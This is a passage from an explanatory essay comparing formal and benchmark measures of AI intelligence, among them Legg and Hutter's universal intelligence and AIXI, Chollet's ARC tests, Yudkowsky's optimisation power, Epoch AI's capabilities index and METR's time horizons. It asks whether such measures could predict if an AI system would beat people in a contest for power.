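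score = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. If the environment is a single game of chess that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, an agent that wins 70% of the time has a *V* of 0.7.

*K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*), so a simple environment counts for more than a complicated one. Some weighting is necessary to keep the sum finite, because there are infinitely many environments.

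Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for a definition.

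The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action has worked best after each observation scores higher, but it fails in a game that rewards it only for changing its action every turn, because it doesn't take its own last action into account. An agent with a longer memory can learn to alternate, but it would still do badly in a game modeled on a playground slide, where climbing brings no immediate reward but leads to a larger reward next turn, because it doesn't plan ahead. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess.

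Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank on this scale. People should do well in very simple environments, but human brains are specialised for information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning programs might already score about as well as people.

### A case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a general learner and a chess program that does nothing useful outside chess. The program lengths are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic simple.

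| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternate left and right | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.303. The chess program scores 1/32, or about 0.031.

However, the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose another machine has chess built in, so the program for chess takes only 1 bit, while those for the two button games take 4 and 5 bits. Their weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32, respectively. The learner now scores 0.125 and the chess program 0.5. The chess program therefore leads fourfold on this machine, although the learner led tenfold on the first and neither agent has changed.

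The choice of machine can greatly change the weights, because each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to the shortest program for anything. Computer scientists often ignore this difference because it hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but it can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

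### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments a higher probability. If it presses left twice and gets a reward only the first time, it can rule out the game that always rewards left, but not the alternating game. At each step, it considers every future that each action could lead to in the remaining environments, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI and the test use the same weights, no agent can do better on average, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

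Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score, because both depend on *K*, which is not computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. In practice they test for many and accept that they may have missed one. An intelligence test could likewise sample environments instead of covering them all. If a computer writes programs by flipping coins, it produces any particular program of *n* bits with probability 2^(−*n*), so short programs come up more often and the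 sample has roughly the right weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype of such a test and used it to compare several artificial agents.

### How to make AIXI score almost zero

Sampling doesn't remove the dependence on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this dependence can be extreme. On a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score, and on another, an AIXI built for a different machine gets almost zero.

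The proof uses an environment in which the first action determines all rewards. Suppose AIXI begins by pressing left. The environment then never rewards any agent that begins by pressing left, and gives every other agent the full reward forever. Leike and Hutter choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI therefore scores less than 0.001, while an agent that begins by pressing right scores more than 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. The other environments keep a thousandth of their previous weight, which is equivalent to making each of their programs about 10 bits longer.

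The choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives AIXI a strong initial belief that departing from a certain routine will end all rewards. If the routine correctly predicts a third of the digits in a binary sequence, AIXI keeps following it, even though random guessing would get half right.

AIXI can't correct this belief because it never tests it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contrasts AIXI's situation with pure prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was, but someone who believes that a door leads to certain death will never open it to find out what is behind it.

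Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural and hope that somebody will identify a natural one. Attempts to do so have failed. One attempt was to find a mathematically privileged machine by comparing how easily machines can imitate one another, but the equations have no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard.

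We also can't avoid the choice by giving every environment the same weight. Every game that rewards pressing left would be matched by another that rewards pressing right, so all agents would get the same score. Hibbard (2008) proved a result of this kind for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "general" has no meaning until somebody specifies the range of tasks and how often each occurs.

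Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were all simple, and they may well be right. Leike and Hutter's result is about the worst case, and it doesn't show that switching between reasonable machines would much change how a language model compares with a chess program.

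### A theory for direction, not for numbers

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, described their use of the measure as "not literal". They use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum that extends far beyond humans, with AIXI as its theoretical end point. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines but doesn't provide a design for a modern one.

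They also consider the objection that success across all computable worlds has little to do with being useful in ours. One could count only tasks that people care about now or might in future, but many of the mathematical guarantees would then be lost.

This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a theory. One can argue that there is room above human level without calculating a score, but saying how far above humans an AI system would have to be requires numbers, and those depend on the machine.

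Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the scores might not predict which agent would win a contest. In the first version of the example, the learner scores ten times as much as the chess program but would lose to it at chess. A struggle for the world's resources is also a single, very complicated environment. If its shortest description took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 1 in 10^301, so an agent could fail at it completely and lose almost nothing from its score.

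A very large difference in scores would still be some evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent close to the maximum must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and some of these contain opponents. But the formula tests each agent separately in the same environments, whereas real competitors start with different amounts of money and different allies.

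AIXI also can't consider the possibility that it faces another agent like itself, because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world and can reason about others of the same kind. This makes the theory more relevant to competition, but it still doesn't let us predict from agents' scores who would win.

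### Learning with little help

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects to any measure of intelligence based on performance, because developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. A program that looked up each situation in a large enough table of good responses could play any video game without understanding anything.

One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

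Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. In simplified form, his measure is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when a task differs greatly from anything the system has met before. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally unfamiliar task. Both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 80 units of experience and the other needs 980. Knowledge and experience together total 100 units for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure, although both now perform equally well.

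Legg and Hutter had considered adding efficiency to their definition and decided against it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But that argument concerns computing resources, while Chollet's formula counts information. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that learn from little data, because an agent usually earns less reward while still learning.

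The larger disagreement is over whether intelligence can be universal. Chollet calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, and compares the mind to the body. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but no amount of fitness would help on Venus. Likewise, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but bad at finding the longest one. He thinks a measure of intelligence has to start from a chosen range of tasks. Somebody still has to choose the tasks, just as somebody has to choose Legg and Hutter's reference machine, but other people can more easily see what a choice of tasks favours.

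*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it.

### The ARC tests

To put his definition into practice, Chollet created ARC, a series of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

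*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs to solve a game it has never seen. If people typically finish in 50 actions and an AI system needs 500, the AI has acquired the skill, but inefficiently. A system beats the test when it needs no more actions than the human baseline, on average across the private games.

AI scores rose quickly in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the annual competition on the second version scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% in 2025. The winner on the third version scored 72.56%, using software that anyone can run offline. Companies' models have scored higher on the third version, but their results depend heavily on the software around the model.

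| Model | Software around it | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None beyond the baseline | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system, AVO | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard setup | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | A setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |

The figures for Opus 5 come from NVIDIA (2026). Those for Astra come from the foundation that runs the test, and EconoTimes (2026) reports both.

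Much of the difference seems to come from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company had earlier tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its previous reasoning and compress its history. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly, so the higher scores may be fairer. The difference may also be a reason to apply Chollet's measure to the whole system, including its memory and tools, because people would face the whole system in a contest.

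The number of actions leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to count. A language model has been trained on a large part of the internet before its first game, and the score doesn't reflect how much training it had. The score also excludes cost, which was $26,000 for Astra's run with the standard setup, though ARC Prize publishes costs alongside scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the ARC tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

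The puzzles may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but its first scores on the ARC games were so low that they puzzled OpenAI.

#### Efficient learners in a contest

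Chollet's measure would be most useful for predicting who wins a contest whose rules keep changing. Suppose one side needs 10 hours to master each new set of rules and the other needs 100. If the rules change every 20 hours, the slower side never has time to master them. The tenfold difference in efficiency will hardly matter if the rules stay the same for years, because both sides will master them.

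OpenAI Five shows both possibilities. It learned extremely inefficiently, but it beat champions because it could practise for 45,000 years. Ordinary players then beat it by adapting to its habits, because it couldn't adapt in return. An AI system with many copies that share what they learn could likewise make up for inefficient learning with more experience, if that experience was available before the contest began.

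### How unlikely was the result?

Yudkowsky starts from results instead of learning. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he suggests ranking all possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and then asking how likely it is that a random outcome would be at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

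An agent that achieves an outcome in the top thousandth has exerted about 10 bits, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about 1. An outcome in the top millionth takes about 20 bits. Putting ten different books in alphabetical order takes about 22 bits, because it means picking one arrangement out of 3,628,800.

This scale has a natural zero, since an agent that achieves the worst possible outcome gets 0 bits, and it doesn't depend on how the agent thinks. But it measures the size of the target, which often doesn't reflect how hard the target is to hit. Putting 100 books in order takes about 525 bits, 24 times as many as for ten books, even though the larger task only requires more patience.

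Bits from different kinds of task are even harder to compare. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined two programs that each produce a file of 10 million binary digits. The first must produce a file in which no two neighbouring digits are the same. Only two files qualify, so the program exerts 9,999,999 bits, though it needs only a few lines of code. The second must produce a pleasant song. Many more files qualify, so it exerts fewer bits, although most people would consider its task far harder.

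Yudkowsky replied that alternating digits seem easy only because we immediately see a shortcut. Something that had to try files at random, and learned only whether each was right, would find the song easier. That is true, but it means the number of bits measures difficulty for a blind search, and neither humans nor AI systems search blindly.

The number also depends on which outcomes we count. If two candidates stand for president, the winner has exerted 1 bit. If we treat all 10 million adults in the country as possible presidents, the same victory is worth about 23 bits. Another commenter described an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. Even if it destroyed the coin and then searched the whole universe to make sure that nobody had tricked it, it would have exerted no more than 1 bit.

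#### Intelligence or wealth?

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's post didn't explain how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Another reader imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then achieve far more than Einstein without becoming more intelligent.

Yudkowsky agrees that raw bits are not intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He would divide the bits by the resources used, and include many kinds of task. But this requires a common unit for money, time and computing power, and a way to combine bits from tasks that aren't comparable. A reader of *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* considered counting bits per second instead, but pointed out that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would raise its score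 without making it intelligent. Yudkowsky says that we can't calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

Optimisation power measures results, so it is closer to power than either Legg and Hutter's score or Chollet's, but it mostly identifies winners after the event. Suppose two agents compete for ten plots of land, and each wants as many as possible. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to divide the plots between them. If one agent takes all ten, it has exerted 10 bits and its rival none. But if we had tested each agent alone beforehand, both would have taken all ten plots and scored 10 bits.

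## How are current AI systems measured against humans?

There is no agreed formula for intelligence, so people who evaluate AI systems mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Each benchmark gives a percentage score, but scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A model that scores 60% on school mathematics may be worse at mathematics than one that scores 20% on research problems. Benchmarks also stop being useful within a few years or even months, because new models get nearly everything right.

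### One number from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to put models on a single scale even if they have never taken the same test. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has an ability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

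A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is high if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because scores then rise sharply once a model is good enough to do them, and low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Apart from the constants, the formula is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Ho and colleagues found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

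For a small example, suppose two tests both have a slope of 2, and three models have taken at least one of them.

| Model | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | Not taken |
| Second | Not taken | 73% |
| Third | 88% | 50% |

The third model took both tests, so its scores can be used to compare the other two models. By the formula, its 88% on the easier test puts it one unit above that test's difficulty, and its 50% on the harder test puts it level with that test's difficulty. The harder test is therefore one unit more difficult. A score of 73% puts a model half a unit above a test's difficulty, so the second model, which scored 73% on the harder test, is one unit ahead of the first, which scored 73% on the easier one. The formula also predicts that the first model would score 27% on the harder test and the second would score 95% on the easier one. The second model's one-unit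 lead would therefore be a gap of 22 percentage points on the easier test and 46 on the harder one.

Like the Elo scale, this one has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses much larger numbers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164.

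Gaps between scores are easier to interpret than ratios. Ho and colleagues suggest using the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, since many people have used both. OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 2.16, was about half a jump better than GPT-4. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Two equal steps on the ECI might take a model first from writing poor essays to writing good ones, and then to being able to run a laboratory.

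### Where would a person go on this scale?

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula only to AI models, but it could include people who took the same tests. Someone who scored 73% on the harder test in the example would be rated the same as the second model.

To compare an AI system with humans, evaluators would first have to choose which humans to use. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all define artificial general intelligence by comparison with humans, but the definitions could mean the best human at each task, a random human or the average human. The choice could make a large difference, because people specialise much more than language models do. A doctor might score 73% on a medical test and 5% on an equally difficult programming test. The best-fitting single ability level would predict 39% on both tests, far from either actual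 score.

The formula also assumes that the same tests are hard for everyone, but people and AI systems often differ in what they find hard, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low first scores on the ARC games showed. A benchmark that is easy for people and hard for AI has no single difficulty, and people's position on the scale would depend on how many such benchmarks Epoch AI included.

Above the level of the best humans, the scale would depend on AI models alone, as with the ratings of the strongest chess programs. When a test is so hard that every person scores close to zero, researchers can estimate its difficulty only from models' scores, and only once some models start to do well. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model tested on them had done badly.

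### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time humans need for a task. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts the task as two hours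 long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

The AI system attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a system had a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of failing doubled each time task length doubled, it would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour ones. Its 80% horizon would be half an hour.

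| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on harder tasks with checkable answers. They report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year.

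METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. The updated set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR more often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks.

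Even the measured times are uncertain, so *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in them. If all the times were too high or too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. Including people who tried and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks would look harder than they do from successful attempts alone. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task it can do today.

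### Why 27 hours is not 27 times one hour

Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be 27 times another. But the hours measure the length of the tasks rather than the model's ability, and a small improvement in a model can add many hours. Suppose a job consists of steps that each take a person six minutes, and a single mistake makes the whole job fail. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, or about seven hours of work. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps, or about 69 hours. Its horizon is ten times as long, but its success rate on a one-hour job has risen only from 90% to 99%.

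The ECI shows how much the multiple depends on the unit. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability predicts its time horizon fairly well, and fitted the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. That is a 48-fold increase, compared with a rise from 1.60 to 2.65 on the other scale. Neither increase means that GPT-5 is 48 times as intelligent as GPT-4.

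A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends on them. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might need only a few hours. The model also can't do everything a professional does in 27 hours. The people METR times are new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

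Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Outside software, horizons can be much longer or shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas such as self-driving and using a computer as a person does. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a model can do 27 hours of programming but only 16 minutes of some other work, its lead over people in programming is weak evidence of how it would do in a contest that depends on the other work.

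### Scoring separate abilities

Some researchers therefore prefer a profile of abilities to a single score. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities group together. Their test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, including reasoning, mathematics, vision, speed and several kinds of memory.

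GPT-4 scored 27% on this test and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. A person with this profile would be extremely unusual. An average over ordinary benchmarks would hide this weakness, since few of them require a model to remember earlier conversations.

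The total still depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%. The weights matter because a gap in one ability may limit what a system can do with the others. For example, an AI system that reasoned well but forgot every negotiation would be a poor diplomat.

The scores also stop at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the models that have since solved famous open problems could not score any higher. The test can therefore show where AI is still behind people, but not how far ahead it is.

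#### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates how much each task demands on 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge as well as features such as how unusual the task is. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

For example, a question might demand level 4 knowledge of chemistry but only level 1 reasoning. A model with level 3 chemistry and level 5 reasoning would probably get it wrong, even though its average ability is well above the average demand. A profile of a model's abilities can help predict its success on new tasks, and the scale can extend beyond human levels. However, someone still has to decide which demands to rate and how to recognise a level of difficulty that no human has dealt with.

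Dhar and colleagues, who want to measure generality instead of intelligence, also consider how success changes with difficulty. They point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy and hard ones alike. Their measure of generality is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty. A small spread means the model is reliable up to some level and then fails.

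This version has four levels of difficulty, numbered 1 to 4. The spread is calculated by multiplying the success rate at each level by the level's squared distance from the average difficulty of the model's successes, adding the results and taking the square root.

| Model | Success at each level | Average | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
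| B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| C | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 2.24 | 0.45 |

Model A has higher generality than model B because it is more predictable. Model C can do everything but has the lowest generality of the three, because its successes cover the widest range. Generality is informative only when the models being compared have similar average scores, and it doesn't measure how far one model is ahead of another or of a person.

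### Is there one general factor?

If a single general ability explained most of AI systems' performance, evaluators could measure that ability and largely ignore each system's particular strengths and weaknesses. Psychologists infer a general ability in humans, called g, from correlations between tests, and researchers can do the same for models.

Several results support the idea that a single number can summarize much of a model's performance across tasks. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, one number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The same number accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), although METR uses different tasks and a different method. *Messier* (2026), which fits a similar formula to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, ranked 74 models in much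 the same order as the ECI, with a correlation of 0.84.

However, newer models are bigger and better trained than older ones, so they do better at almost everything. That alone would produce strong correlations between scores on different tests, even if no single ability lay behind them. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time, just as a fair test of shoe size and vocabulary would compare children of the same age.

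Models with similar overall scores can rank differently on particular skills. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the ECI by two points over Fable 5.1 and set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found that two patterns explained most of the variation between models. The first was close to general ability, and he called the second "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to be good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. A general score may therefore work well for comparing GPT-4 with Astra but poorly for choosing between Astra and its closest rival.

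Most benchmarks also use tasks that a computer can mark, and AI companies can train their models on similar tasks. The general score may not capture what other work requires. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

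In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. One organisation's work is a small sample, but Epoch AI also publishes the ECI, so it has no obvious reason to make high scores look less impressive.

Companies' internal figures support this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. The charts may instead be accurate for self-contained programming tasks and wrong for messier work, as METR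 itself warns.

The evidence suggests that today's models have something like a general factor, at least on the tasks that benchmarks cover. This factor is useful for tracking progress over several years. But a model could be far ahead of people on it and still be worse than them at judging which research is worth doing, so the factor alone can't show whether AI would win a contest that depends on such judgements.

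### What the measures leave out

Benchmark questions are set before the model sees them and stay the same however it approaches them. An opponent would look for the model's weak points and keep exploiting them, as ordinary players did against OpenAI Five. A high ECI score doesn't show how well a model would cope with such an opponent, or how quickly it would adapt.

Most scores also describe one system working on one task, not a group. METR avoids tasks that people could easily split up. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. This makes sense for measuring how well a model handles complexity, but it leaves out the advantage that Karnofsky's 300 million copies would have. The ECI also leaves out speed and price. Two models could have the same score even if one were a hundred times cheaper and its owner could afford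 a hundred times as many copies.

The longest tasks are still short compared with a campaign for power, which could last years. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 2,000, about a year's work for one person, in a little under two years. Even then, the measure would cover a year of largely solitary work on a well-defined problem. Winning an election or building a company takes many people, and the goal may have to change along the way.

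These measures include hardly any physical work. METR's comparison of different areas included self-driving, but METR's main tasks and most of the ECI's benchmarks need only a computer. A model could therefore rank first on both measures without being able to do physical work, such as repairing the power supply it runs on.

Finally, these scores usually compare AI with people working without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot study of people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A person can therefore become a much stronger competitor within a few months by switching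 to a newer model, without learning anything. Because this speed-up compares two AI tools, measuring what the person adds would also require results from Fable 5 working alone.

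## What would a measure have to capture to answer the question?

A useful measure would let someone compare an AI system with a group of people before a conflict and predict which side would win. No existing measure can do this, but the reasons each one fails give seven requirements for a better one.

### Opponents who adapt

Ordinary players beat OpenAI's Dota 2 system by exploiting patterns in its play that no fixed set of questions would have revealed. The measure therefore has to include opponents who can study the system and try again.

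An AI could be tested against other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues suggest zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because games like chess can still separate strong players from weak ones above human level. But two-player zero-sum games don't measure the ability to make allies, and Cortés would have failed without his. How to test superhuman cooperation is still an open question.

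### A stated human side

Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which people it refers to and what tools they can use. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, add that AI researchers often use whichever people are easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. In their comparison, the best models scored 85–88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which domain experts average about 70%. These scores don't show how the models would do against ten experts who could discuss the answers, or against one expert who could also use a model.

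A human score also goes out of date, because people get faster when they switch to a newer AI model, as they did in METR's pilot study. The measure has to state how many people are on the human side, what tools they have and when they were tested.

### Weights for abilities that bring power

A measure that counts all weaknesses equally will be a poor guide to an AI system's power, because some weaknesses are easier to work around than others. A system that can't solve a Rubik's Cube can pay somebody to do it, but one that forgets every negotiation will struggle to build a coalition.

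With results from enough contests between AI systems, researchers could choose the weights by estimating how much planning, persuasion or programming contributed to winning, much as the Swedish study of chief executives did for cognitive scores, personality and height. The weights would hold only for contests with similar rules. For example, persuasion is worth more where one official can hand over control than where a hundred people have to agree.

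How a measure combines abilities also matters. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) scores ten features of an AI system from 0 to 1, including planning, memory and coordination, and takes their weighted geometric mean. If nine equally weighted scores are 0.9 and the tenth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the geometric mean is only 0.57. If the tenth is 0, the geometric mean is also 0. This method suits a weakness that nobody can work around, such as the diplomat's bad memory, but it penalizes failure at the Rubik's Cube too heavily.

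### What extra copies add

Epoch AI's index gives a model the same score whether its owner runs one copy or a million, so a measure of AI's advantage over humans also has to include the number of copies and their speed. Although the copies are easy to count, estimating how much they add is much harder.

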